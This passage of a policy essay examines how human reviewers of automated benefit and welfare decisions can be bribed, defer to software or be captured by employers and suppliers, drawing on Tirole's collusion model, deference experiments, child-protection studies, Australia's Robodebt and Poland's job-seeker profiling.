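The number of reviewers appears only on the left-hand side. When there are fewer reviewers, each has more paying cases and so stands to gain more from the same risk.

If N is 1,200, b is £200, p is 20% and L is £250,000 in Dallow's office, each of three reviewers could sell 400 approvals for a total of £80,000. Each reviewer's expected gain is £64,000 and expected loss is £50,000, so they accept. With four reviewers, the expected gain falls to £48,000, so they refuse. With 100, each could sell only 12 approvals, for an expected gain of £1,920. The agency would need a detection probability of about 24% to deter three reviewers, but 1% would be enough to deter 100.

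The comparison depends heavily on p being the same in both offices, which depends on how the agency checks its reviewers. At the VA, a specialist reviews three to five randomly selected claims from each rater every month. If Dallow's agency checked five claims a month from each reviewer, or 60 a year, the sample would have at least a 95% chance of including a bought claim in either office, because bought claims make up 5% of every reviewer's work. Recognising that somebody paid for the claim is much harder, so p could still be only 20%. At that rate of checking, p could plausibly be the same in both offices, but the larger one would have to carry out 6,000 checks a year and the smaller one only 180. If the larger office also did only 180, it would check fewer than two claims per reviewer a year, and the chance that a reviewer's sample included a bought claim would fall to about 9%.

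The risk of exposure might instead grow with each bribe, for instance because any applicant could talk. Suppose each bought approval has an independent one in 2,000 chance of exposing the scheme. A reviewer with 400 buyers then has about an 18% chance of being exposed, and one with 12 buyers has a 0.6% chance. Both still profit on average because the £200 bribe exceeds the expected loss of about £125 per case, so the number of reviewers hardly matters. Smaller teams are therefore more tempted if the risk applies to the scheme as a whole, but not much more if each bribe adds its own risk.

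Having few reviewers could raise or lower what each one stands to lose (L). An agency with three reviewers can afford to pay them well, which gives them more to lose. But it may also hesitate to dismiss someone who does a third of the work.

Pure self-interest is the least realistic assumption, since many officials would refuse any bribe. The formula is more useful for comparing temptations than for predicting behaviour. Taken literally, it implies that all three reviewers would sell approvals and all 1,200 paying applicants would get one, whereas the expected number under the 1% model is 12.

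### Tirole's model of collusion

Tirole (1985) looks at the same temptation from the employer's side in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, an economics working paper that became a journal article in 1986. The paper is theoretical and covers organisations in general, with examples such as foremen, auditors and defence officials. It isn't about automation.

The model has three levels. The principal, an employer, wants work done, an agent does it, and a supervisor observes the agent and reports to the principal. In human review, the agency corresponds to the principal, the applicant to the agent and the reviewer to the supervisor. In Tirole's main example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer inspects a sample. The principal sees only that the parts have arrived.

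If the principal can observe every payment between the engineer and the worker, the problem is easy to solve. The principal pays the engineer a fixed salary, which gives the engineer no reason to lie, and bases the worker's pay on the engineer's reports.

Hidden payments ruin this arrangement, because the worker gains from a favourable report and can share the gain with the engineer. Cutting the engineer's pay whenever the reports are bad doesn't help, because then both of them want good reports. In this example the principal would do better not to hire an engineer. The result is better if the principal can later observe something related to the true quality, such as whether parts break, and tie the engineer's pay to that.

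Tirole focuses mostly on favours rather than money, because money leaves evidence. For example, workers can spare their foreman a strike, and defence contractors can give jobs to the civil servants they dealt with.

In the 1986 version, the supervisor can hide evidence but not forge it. The principal can then prevent collusion by paying the supervisor more for an incriminating report than the agent offers as a bribe. The agent will offer up to the full amount at stake. If a false housing claim is worth £5,000, the agency may have to promise the reviewer more than £5,000 for reporting it, which would use up everything the agency saved. The agency might not have to pay often, since people who expect a reviewer to report them would make fewer false claims.

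The risk of punishment reduces the reward needed to keep reviewers honest. In the example with three reviewers, each can expect to gain £14,000 from the scheme after allowing for the possible loss, or £35 for each of 400 claims. If all the bought claims are false, a reward of slightly more than £35 per report would make honesty the better choice, even though the bribe is £200.

But such a reward would put Dallow at risk. The assumption that reviewers can't forge evidence is supposed to protect honest applicants, because it leaves reviewers with nothing to report about them. Dallow's tax record does show £910, though, so a reviewer could earn the reward by reporting that figure and leaving out the payslips, or could demand money from her in exchange for not reporting it.

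Tirole's model includes the length of a relationship but not the number of reviewers. No court will enforce a hidden deal, so each side has to trust the other to keep it, and people trust each other more easily when they expect to deal with each other again. Dallow, who applies once, has no such relationship. A broker who files 300 claims a year would deal with each reviewer about 100 times if there were three reviewers, but only three times if there were 100. A small office may therefore make bribes easier to arrange as well as more profitable to accept. Tirole suggests keeping relationships short, for instance by moving officials between posts, but also cites the standard view that long relationships help an employer learn about its workers.

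The evidence in the working paper is thin. Much of it comes from the sociologist Michel Crozier's fieldwork in two French state organisations, where foremen usually sided with their workers, and Tirole calls some of the rest "casual observation". None of it measures whether smaller groups of supervisors collude more.

Tirole also points out that collusion can do harm without making anyone rich, because a principal who expects it will stop relying on the supervisor's judgement and impose rigid rules. An agency that imposed such rules on its reviewers would lose most of the benefit of having them, because Dallow needs a reviewer who is free to decide that late holiday pay isn't fraud.

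### Depending on one expert

Small teams have problems even when everybody is honest. If one of the three reviewers in Dallow's office is away, the other two have eight minutes per claim instead of 12. If they keep to 12 minutes, the queue grows by 40 claims a day and reaches 800 after four weeks. In an office with only one reviewer, nobody can decide the flagged claims while that reviewer is away. The agency must then delay them or let the software's recommendation stand, which in Dallow's case is a refusal.

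When an expert leaves for good, the agency may lose knowledge it never wrote down, such as which employers pay holiday money late and which mismatches in the tax data are harmless. A replacement can learn the official procedure from a manual but may have to learn the rest by making mistakes that harm claimants.

Nobody can contradict a sole expert, and this is the hardest problem to notice. Tirole observes that a supervisor's superior expertise lets them overstate the quality of an agent's work. A manager could read the whole file without seeing that the decision was wrong, whether the expert was favouring someone or had been making an honest mistake for years. The VA has peers randomly audit the specialists who check its raters, which is possible only because it has several people who know the work. Derek Debus, a lawyer who represents veterans, told The War Horse that even this was like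 police officers investigating themselves. Debus would rather count how many appeals succeed or are sent back for another review, which brings in a judgement from outside the office, but only about claimants who appeal.

There is still a reasonable case for concentrating expertise. The VA's inspector general examined claims from people exposed to contaminated water at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base, between 1953 and 1987. The Blaze reports that the Louisville regional office, which had a team dedicated to these claims, made errors in 8% of them, while other offices had error rates as high as 40%. The comparison isn't an experiment, and 40% is the worst result among the other offices, so the benefit of specialising may be smaller than it looks. But the gap is large enough that an agency would be unwise to scatter rare and difficult cases among hundreds of generalists just to make bribery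 harder. It could give them to a specialist team, as Louisville did, and make the team large enough for members to cover for one another and to disagree.

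## How reviewers come to defer to the system

Reviewers can agree with the software almost every time, even on a team large enough for them to disagree with one another. This can happen with diligent, honest reviewers because agreeing is usually quicker than disagreeing and safer for them.

### Why agreeing is easier

Ruth Dallow's reviewer sees the recommendation to refuse before seeing anything about Dallow, so the reviewer starts by looking for reasons to reject it. There are none on the first screen, because it summarizes Dallow's file as a score and two words, and the payslips are in the second tab.

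When the software is good, reviewers rarely find a mistake by checking its recommendations. If a proper check takes five minutes and one recommendation in 100 is wrong, a reviewer must spend 500 minutes on average, more than a full working day, to find one mistake. Checking becomes less rewarding as the software improves. Yet even at this low error rate, an office with 24,000 flagged claims a year would receive 240 wrong recommendations.

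Errors can also look rarer than they are. If the scores in Dallow's office are accurate probabilities, 19% of the claims that score 0.81 are genuine, so wrong refusals should be fairly common. But a reviewer who never opens the payslips won't notice them, and won't hear about them from claimants who don't appeal.

Disagreeing also takes more work, because the reviewer must write a reason for each override within the 12 minutes allowed per claim, and a daily target would add to the time pressure. Fear of blame also discourages overrides. A reviewer who accepts a wrong refusal shares the fault with the supplier and the managers who bought the software, but if the reviewer overrides a correct refusal, the file shows a payment to a fraudster with the reviewer's name and reasons below it. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) describes an older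 idea from automation research called the "moral buffer", in which people feel less responsible for a decision when a machine seems to be in charge.

### What the experiments found

In three online experiments in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found little deference, although this account predicts a lot. They tested whether people follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert who gives the same advice. Participants played members of a school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance, supposedly with 95% accuracy. Half the participants read that an algorithm had produced the score, and the other half read that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation, so participants had to decide whether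 to trust the score or the evaluation.

Most participants believed the evaluation. In the first study, with 605 members of the public, 11.5% of those given the algorithm's evaluation let the lowest-scoring teacher go, compared with 11.9% of those given the consultants'. In the second, with 904, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The third study had 1,345 civil servants, who followed the algorithm's evaluation less often (4.8%) than the consultants' (8.6%).

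The second study also tested selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. For about half the participants, the lowest-scoring teacher had the Moroccan surname El Amrani instead of a Dutch one. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% of those who saw the name El Amrani let the teacher go, compared with 8.6% of those who saw a Dutch name. The difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which the researchers could use because they had predicted its direction. The bias was not specific to algorithms. The gap was nearly seven percentage points when the score came from consultants and one point when it came from an algorithm, though the difference between those gaps may be due to chance.

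The pattern reversed among the civil servants, of whom 5.0% let El Amrani go and 8.3% let the Dutch teacher go. They took part in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm with nationality among its criteria to select applicants for manual checks, and had wrongly accused many families, mostly with dual nationality, of fraud. A third of the civil servants mentioned the case when asked for an example of a government algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them wary, but concede that people on a government-linked panel may also have wanted to look unprejudiced. In the scandal itself, however, the Dutch data protection authority found that officials had discriminated in their own investigations, and that the automated selection was discriminatory too.

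*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment on whether people would resist an AI they knew to be discriminatory. The team, mostly from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan, and earned more if a chosen applicant performed well. One group chose alone. A second group received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. Participants knew which kind of AI they had, and the screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade.

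Participants followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very much. Even when the gap was large, they chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Yet the recommendations still changed who succeeded, so advice that people reject nearly half the time can still tilt thousands of decisions the same way. Participants without an AI favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, and the generic AI turned it into discrimination against women.

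Interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants revealed another kind of deference, to their employers. They saw their role as representing the company, did not want to challenge its guidelines, and put its interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also complained that they never found out whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right. Thirteen volunteers from private firms are weak evidence about officials, but their deference to employers suggests that reviewers who are willing to disagree with a system may still not challenge the employer who chose its settings.

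Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested more directly what happens when disagreeing takes extra work. They asked 2,784 American crowdworkers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Half only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the others also had to enter the right one. Those with the extra work made fewer corrections and let more errors through. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't fall (it was 68%, against 66% for the others). The extra work apparently made people more likely to accept the AI's figures, right or wrong. In a benefits office where most recommendations are right, requiring written reasons for overrides could therefore improve overall accuracy while leaving people like Dallow worse off.

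A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been doing their best, or that the bonus was too small. The type of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of simple slips, such as a wrong digit, but only 31% of errors they could not recognise without understanding the rules for what counts as an emission.

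The experiment closest to Dallow's situation was about American food assistance. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about eligibility and related rules. Some answered alone and got 49% right. The others saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot whose accuracy the researchers set between 53% and 100%. The best chatbots, at 96% or more, raised caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points, and the worst raised it by eight.

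The researchers measured the harm from bad advice on 35 questions for which some participants had seen a wrong suggestion. Caseworkers without help got 38% of these right, and a wrong suggestion lowered that by 18 percentage points. On the easy questions, which at least three quarters of unaided caseworkers answered correctly, wrong suggestions reduced accuracy by about two thirds, though only four of the 35 were easy. Caseworkers also did not always follow good advice. Even with a chatbot that was always right, they got only 65% of the hard questions right.

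Gosciak and colleagues attribute both mistakes to people's inability to tell good suggestions from bad ones. The correlation between the chatbot's actual accuracy and caseworkers' estimates of it was 0.04, close to zero. Caseworkers reported following it about 70% of the time, whatever its quality. These caseworkers help people apply for many programmes and do not decide claims, so specialist officials might do better.

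### What happens in child protection offices

Agencies often present staff discretion as the safeguard against a bad score, as Green found Allegheny County did when defending its child-welfare tool. Transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, suggest that staff can use that discretion. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses the transcripts, which cover 207 reports of abuse or neglect that teams of caseworkers discussed when deciding which to investigate. For a randomly chosen subset, the team also had a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would be removed from home within two years. The team looked at the score only after discussing the report and reaching a view.

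The scores changed two decisions. In one, the team had meant to drop an allegation of physical abuse that lacked crucial details, but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. In the other, the team saw a score of 20 and alerted colleagues who were already handling a case about the same child. Otherwise, caseworkers ignored middling scores, which one of them called "useless", and explained away scores that didn't match their own judgment. They said the model gave too much weight to old incidents or lacked the information that the family already had a social worker. They never questioned a score that matched their judgment, so the tool could make a mistaken team more confident but could seldom get it to change its decision.

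Blame was also a concern. One team that wanted to drop a report worried that a supervisor would reverse the decision "because of the score". Even caseworkers who are not swayed by a score may have to consider whether a supervisor will be.

The transcripts come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were watching. Larger studies find more influence, though they differ on which cases it affects. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examined a county whose computer system could display scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Across about 130,000 records, access to the scores made teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk reports but had no such effect on higher-risk ones, and its influence faded over time. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron,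 Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) found nearly the reverse in a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals. Supervisors who saw the score arranged more foster placements and services for the children at highest risk and changed little for the rest. Part of the difference may be that the first study looked at whether to open an investigation, while the second looked at what to do for the child.

Influence of this sort isn't necessarily deference. In a large field experiment, Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, let teams consult a score, if they wished, for a random selection of reported families. The teams did so in at least 73% of decisions, and the children's wellbeing improved. A team that takes a dangerous case more seriously because of a good score has used the software properly. Selective adherence isn't inevitable either. Rittenhouse (2026) found that Allegheny County's tool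 reduced the disparities between Black and white children in investigations and removals from home, and Baron and colleagues found no evidence that scores widened racial gaps. (Some of this research comes from people close to the tools. Vaithianathan works at the New Zealand university centre that helped to develop Douglas County's, though a finding of modest, fading effects hardly flatters such products.)

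### Why the findings conflict

The studies put people in quite different positions.

| Study | Who decided | What could reveal a wrong output | When the output appeared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | Members of the public, then civil servants | A written evaluation beside the score | With the evidence | Between 5% and 12% followed the algorithm's score |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Personnel and banking staff | The applicants' details, in the same table | With the evidence | Weak influence, equal for fair and biased AI |
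| Beck and colleagues | Crowdworkers | The company's own table | With the evidence | Caught 82% of simple slips and 31% of errors about rules |
| Gosciak and colleagues | Nonprofit caseworkers | Their own knowledge of the rules | With the question | Wrong suggestions cut accuracy by 18 points |
| Eiermann and colleagues | Child protection teams | The full report and family history | After discussion | Two decisions changed |

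The conflict is partly about definitions. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc counted automation bias only if people followed an algorithm more than a human expert. Their comparison would not detect deference in someone who trusts any confidently stated number, whatever its source. The food-assistance experiment would, because it compared advice with no advice.

How visible the contrary evidence is probably matters more. The school board members could see at a glance that the low-scoring teacher had a good evaluation, while the food-assistance caseworkers had to remember a rule, and many couldn't. Dallow's payslips fall somewhere in between, because they would settle the matter, but only for someone who opened the second tab.

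Workload and stakes differ as well. The school board members made one imaginary decision, with no other cases waiting. The Douglas County teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, the same time Dallow's reviewer has, but they shared the work among several people, followed a formal procedure, and knew a mistake could leave a child in danger. None of the experiments lasted long enough for participants to get used to a system that was nearly always right. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc note that the older evidence of automation bias comes from aviation and healthcare, where people work with reliable equipment every day, and they expect deference to grow as officials gain similar experience.

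The Dutch scandal probably lowered deference for a while. Without a recent scandal, a lone reviewer who must check thousands of similar claims and search for contrary evidence seems likely to defer much more than the school board members did. No experiment here has tested officials in exactly that position.

### Judging first, explanations and training

In *Bias in the Loop*, an article on American anti-fraud work, Ugale (2026) argues that over-reliance on risk scores is a predictable result of pressure, and that agencies should treat it as a design problem. An obvious design change is to have reviewers record a provisional decision before they see the recommendation. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) uses the term "cognitive forcing functions" for interface measures like this, which prompt people to think harder about an AI's advice.

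The Douglas County teams assessed cases before seeing the score and rarely deferred to it, but no team there saw the score first, so the order may not have been the reason. *A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge* tested the order directly in a simulation of welfare decisions. Four open-source language models acted as the reviewers and made 16,070 decisions, while a mathematical model tracked how their attention and trust shifted under a workload. When the language models saw the recommendation before making a provisional assessment, their rate of correcting errors in routine cases fell by 16.7 to 43.1 percentage points. More accurate software also made them rely on it more in unusual cases, but only if its advice came first. The paper presents these results as hypotheses to test on people, and agencies should treat them that way, since language models may not tire or fear blame as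 officials do.

Judging first also has drawbacks. The Douglas County teams may well have dismissed useful warnings along with misleading ones. A reviewer in a hurry might type a careless provisional answer just to reach the recommendation. Hiding the score, as Britain's benefits department does for Universal Credit advances, prevents reviewers from deferring to it but also deprives them of any help it could offer.

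The evidence that explanations help is weaker. The personnel and banking professionals could see on the screen that the biased AI gave applicants credit for being men, but they followed it as readily as the fair one. Everyone who had an AI also had explanations, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done worse without explanations. Gosciak and colleagues suggest having chatbots quote the relevant policy word for word so that caseworkers can check it. Checking takes time and motivation, however, and almost 37% of their participants failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions closely. The researchers are also doubtful about warnings, which can make people distrust correct advice, and about confidence scores, which may not help when people and software make similar mistakes. They raise the possibility of not using a chatbot for questions that could decide someone's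 eligibility.

Training on failures is based on the assumption that people who have seen a system go wrong will check it more carefully. Beck and colleagues tried something like this by making the AI's first three figures wrong for half their participants. It didn't change how well they checked the next seven. This was weak training, since participants apparently had to spot the three errors themselves. A course that showed people what they had missed might do better.

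Experience doesn't seem to fill the gap. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) examined a child abuse hotline where a technical glitch had affected the risk scores, and found no evidence that experienced workers were better at compensating for it. In Douglas County, staff had three hours of compulsory training, and some admitted they hadn't read the materials. The best sign that knowing about failures can change behaviour is still the response of Dutch civil servants to the benefits scandal, and nobody knows how long that response lasted.

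The emissions experiment suggests two other measures. One is to have one person decide whether an output is wrong and another correct it, which removes the first person's reason to let errors pass. The other is to include sceptics among the reviewers. Participants with a lower opinion of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Of all these measures, judging first looks the most promising for a benefits office, mainly because it forces the reviewer to open the file. An agency should still test it on its own staff, using cases whose answers it knows, before relying on it.

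### How deference helps corruption

If reviewers accept most of what the system recommends, someone who wants a particular result can get it by controlling what goes into the system, with little need to bribe a reviewer. A broker who learns that a mismatch with tax records raises the score can file false claims that match the records, and no reviewer sees those that score below the threshold. A false claim that does reach a reviewer is most likely to pass if it looks consistent on the page and is wrong only under the rules. The crowdworkers missed 69% of errors like that, even though no one was trying to deceive them. Beck and colleagues warn that poor checking may favour companies that report their emissions in unclear or misleading ways.

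Officials often supply the inputs too. For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Saxena and Guha (2023) spent two years observing an agency where caseworkers dealt with algorithms daily and had to collect information for them. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* examined a risk assessment that more than 30 American states have adopted, and found that its scores did not match how caseworkers who used it described the families in their notes. Neither study is about corruption, but if an official's entry can differ from the official's own notes by accident, it can also differ on purpose, and the next reviewer will see only a score. The Loop's *Wicked problems are not algorithmic puzzles* argues that human review may come too late once an algorithm has defined the categories and options. Review may also come too late once somebody has falsified the facts.

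A corrupt reviewer can also use the system's recommendations to hide misconduct. To release a flagged claim in Dallow's office, a bribed reviewer normally has to override the recommendation and write down a reason, which leaves a trace. But if reviewers can correct the income field and run the score again, the bribed reviewer can change £910 to £640, so that the system recommends payment and the log shows an ordinary acceptance. Harming someone is even easier, because a reviewer who wants to hurt a former partner or a friend's business rival can accept a refusal that deserved a second look. If questioned, the reviewer can say that the system recommended it, just as an honest but careless colleague would.

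Reviewers can also hide corruption behind overrides. The Douglas County caseworkers had sensible reasons for dismissing scores, such as old incidents that no longer mattered, and they were probably sincere, but a bribed reviewer could write the same reasons. An investigator may therefore learn very little from a single file, and the agency would have to compare agreement rates across many cases or plant claims whose correct answers it already knows.

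## How employers, suppliers and outside interests capture reviewers

If a captured reviewer refuses Ruth Dallow's claim, the refusal may benefit the reviewer's employer, the firm that sold the software, or someone outside government.

### The theory of regulatory capture

The idea of capture comes from the study of agencies that regulate industries. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the American economist George Stigler argued that industries generally seek out the regulation they get, and that it works mainly for their benefit. One of his examples was American states' weight limits for trucks. A low limit is worth a lot to a railway that competes with trucks, but it costs each buyer of the trucked goods very little. The railway therefore has a reason to lobby, while the buyers hardly notice, so politicians hear mostly from the railway.

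Later writers described less obvious forms of capture. In 2010, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described information capture, in which firms send an agency more technical material than its staff or the firms' critics can work through. James Kwak, writing in 2014 about financial regulators before the 2008 crisis, described cultural capture. Regulators may come to share an industry's worldview because they identify with its people, admire them or know them socially.

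Only part of this applies to an individual reviewer. Stigler was explaining how rules are made, and Dallow's reviewer doesn't make any. His theory also requires a small group with a lot to gain, whereas housing claimants are numerous, poor and unorganised. In Dallow's case, the parties with a lot to gain are the agency, which wants savings, and the supplier, which wants its contract renewed. Stigler's theory fits better where the applicants are firms that come back every year, as in procurement, tax or licensing. Information and cultural capture apply most easily to individual reviewers, because they depend on what particular people know and whom they respect.

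Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the 2014 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reserve "capture" for cases where the industry itself intends and acts to shift regulation in its favor. By that test, pressure from a reviewer's employer isn't capture. A wider sense that includes such pressure is more useful for human review, since an employer has far more power over a reviewer than most industries do. But Carpenter and Moss also complain that people diagnose capture on thin evidence, and that warning applies here too. A run of harsh decisions might come from capture, bad training, or an honest reading of a harsh rule.

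### Targets and promotion

An employer sets the reviewer's workload, writes the appraisal and decides who gets promoted. It can use all of these to influence decisions without telling anyone to refuse a claim.

Suppose Dallow's agency credits each refusal with the £5,000 it would otherwise have paid, and compares its reviewers on their totals. If one in ten wrongly refused claimants appeals and wins, the agency subtracts those cases but still counts the other nine as savings. A reviewer who wrongly refuses 100 claims therefore adds £450,000 to their total, while a colleague who correctly pays the same 100 adds nothing. After a few years, the reviewers with the best figures are running the teams and training the newcomers. The newcomers may never hear about a target, only that a mismatch with the tax data is normally a reason to refuse. The Joint Research Centre's experiment, in which personnel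 and banking staff put their employers' interests above their own view of fairness, suggests that many would go along with this.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an agency does without most of its reviewers in pursuit of savings. The government launched the scheme in 2015 to recover supposed benefit overpayments, hoping to save billions of dollars. According to InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023), it wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or roughly A$2,000 each.

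The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes how the software checked for overpayments. It divided a person's annual income, as recorded by the tax office, evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the agency asked the person to prove that they had reported correctly. If they couldn't, it demanded the money back.

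Averaging annual income gives the wrong result for anyone with irregular work. Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would wrongly calculate A$1,000 of hidden earnings in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits.

Accounts of Robodebt differ on whether staff rubber-stamped these debts or had largely lost the job of checking them, and the answer depends on the version of the scheme. Services Australia, the agency that now runs the payments, lists four versions. Staff worked on cases in the first, the "PAYG Manual Intervention Process" (PAYG is the Australian system of deducting tax from wages). BTW Media, a technology news site, says staff became more involved again after later changes.

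The Online Compliance Intervention, which came in between, was the version that drew public criticism by the end of 2016. As the anti-corruption commission summarises it, the process went from the comparison to the invitation to the demand, with no step at which an official checked whether the inferred income was real. ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, reports that the department wanted to carry out as many interventions in a week as it usually did in a year. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme considered the removal of people from the process a key factor in the harm. It is therefore more accurate to say that the department largely removed human checks from this version than that staff rubber-stamped the debts.

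The department moved what checking remained to the recipients, who had to enter old pay details or get records from former employers, for debts that could go back to the 2010–11 tax year. The software could not make allowances for someone whose employer had closed. The Royal Commission, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, called the system "extremely rigid" and found that it would follow its coded rules until a person changed them.

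With so little review of individual debts, the people best placed to stop Robodebt were those who examined the scheme as a whole. Some of them objected. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had advised that using averaged income to determine entitlement was unlawful. But the Royal Commission found that the proposal ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began looking into the scheme in early 2017, the department had new legal advice. The Royal Commission found that this advice was incorrect and that pressure on the lawyer who gave it had influenced it.

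That lawyer is probably the closest example of a reviewer captured by an employer, though a single opinion written under pressure is not a lasting shift. Other officials deceived the reviewers. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found serious corrupt conduct by two people. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager in the department that ran the scheme, had intentionally misled policy officials in 2015 during work on the proposal to ministers, and that Serena Wilson, of the policy department, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four people. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because key admissions they had made to it were not admissible in a criminal court.

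In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The scheme ran until September 2019, when the government's own Solicitor-General advised that it did not. Reviewers who depend on the agency for their facts can therefore reach the agency's preferred answer in good faith, and this failure is hard to distinguish from capture by the result alone.

### Poland's profiles for job seekers

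Poland's job centres, unlike Robodebt, kept reviewers who could override the software. From 2014 to 2019, their algorithm gave each unemployed person a profile that determined what help they could apply for. An adviser interviewed the person at a computer, and the system scored each item of information from 0 to 8, according to GISWatch, a publication on technology and human rights. Questions that sounded open had fixed answers. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, notes that "What is the main obstacle for returning to the job market" had 22. The algorithm put 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

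People in the third profile were the least likely to get help. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the government's plan to scrap the profiling system, reports that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely than others to be placed in it. In the government's evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed.

Yet advisers overrode the algorithm in fewer than one case in 100, according to figures from Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights foundation that campaigned against the system. If advisers had shared their offices' low opinion of profiling and felt free to act on it, they would surely have overridden the algorithm more often.

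Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to find out why advisers so rarely overrode an algorithm. The advisers were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to contradict it. The researchers attribute this partly to the policy, which was ambiguous and came with electronic surveillance of staff, and partly to working conditions and how each manager interpreted the policy. The European Data Protection Supervisor pointed out that some of those managers discouraged or banned changes to the algorithm's results.

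The override rate also understates how much advisers disagreed with the algorithm, because some worked around it instead of overriding it. For instance, an adviser who thought someone belonged in the second profile could pick whichever of the 22 obstacles was more likely to produce that result. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (2018), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, found that the interview required many judgements about people for which no legal rule existed. A low override rate can therefore mean that advisers trusted the algorithm, that they feared their managers, or that they had learned to get the answer they wanted from it. Working around the algorithm may help the person being interviewed, but it hides the algorithm's errors from everyone else and gives staff practice in a technique that a corrupt adviser could use.

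The pressure started above local managers. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, compared the algorithm with the law it was supposed to carry out and found differences that went well beyond what programming required. The labour ministry and the employment service had made many of the decisions behind these differences, out of public view. Based on the academic literature, the researchers had expected to trace them to programmers and data analysts.

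The ministry had a reason to work through software. Job centres had belonged to local government since 2000, so it could not tell them whom to help, but it could propose laws and develop their computer systems. Help was also scarce. In 2011, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people took part in an employment programme, while about 90% belonged to groups that the law treated as priorities. Until 2014, job centre staff largely decided who got help. Profiling moved much of that choice into a scoring rule that the ministry controlled, and left advisers with a formal power to disagree.

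Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system before the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled on procedural grounds that it violated data-protection standards. A later government withdrew the system, but not because of the advisers' overrides.

### Dependence on the supplier

A supplier may control most of what reviewers know about the software, even though it has no authority over them. In Dallow's office, the firm that sold the model might train the reviewers, write the manual and run the helpdesk. A reviewer who notices that late holiday pay keeps triggering the words "income mismatch" reports it to that helpdesk. If the firm records the problem as an error in the tax office's data, it never appears in the model's accuracy figures, which the firm also compiles. The reviewer then reads in the next training session that the model is highly accurate. Everyone in the office now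 has a better opinion of the model than it deserves, although nobody has lied. This is small-scale information capture, and a declaration of interests wouldn't reveal it because no one has an interest to declare.

Secrecy makes it harder for a reviewer to ask questions. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur note that agencies and firms often restrict access to the code behind automated decisions, citing fraud prevention or commercial secrecy, and that few outsiders have the skills to read it. The court in *Loomis* ordered that sentencing judges be cautioned, among other things, that the company behind COMPAS treated its formula as a trade secret, which had prevented disclosure of how the tool weighed its factors. Judges therefore had to decide whether to disagree with a score without knowing how it was calculated.

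The cost of switching suppliers then discourages the agency from acting on the faults its reviewers find. Suppose a replacement for the housing model would cost £6 million to buy and install and would last five years. If the agency counts only its own money, it should tolerate any fault that costs it less than £1.2 million a year. This calculation leaves out Dallow's missed rent. A manager who has done it has little use for a reviewer who keeps finding faults, and reviewers usually notice this.

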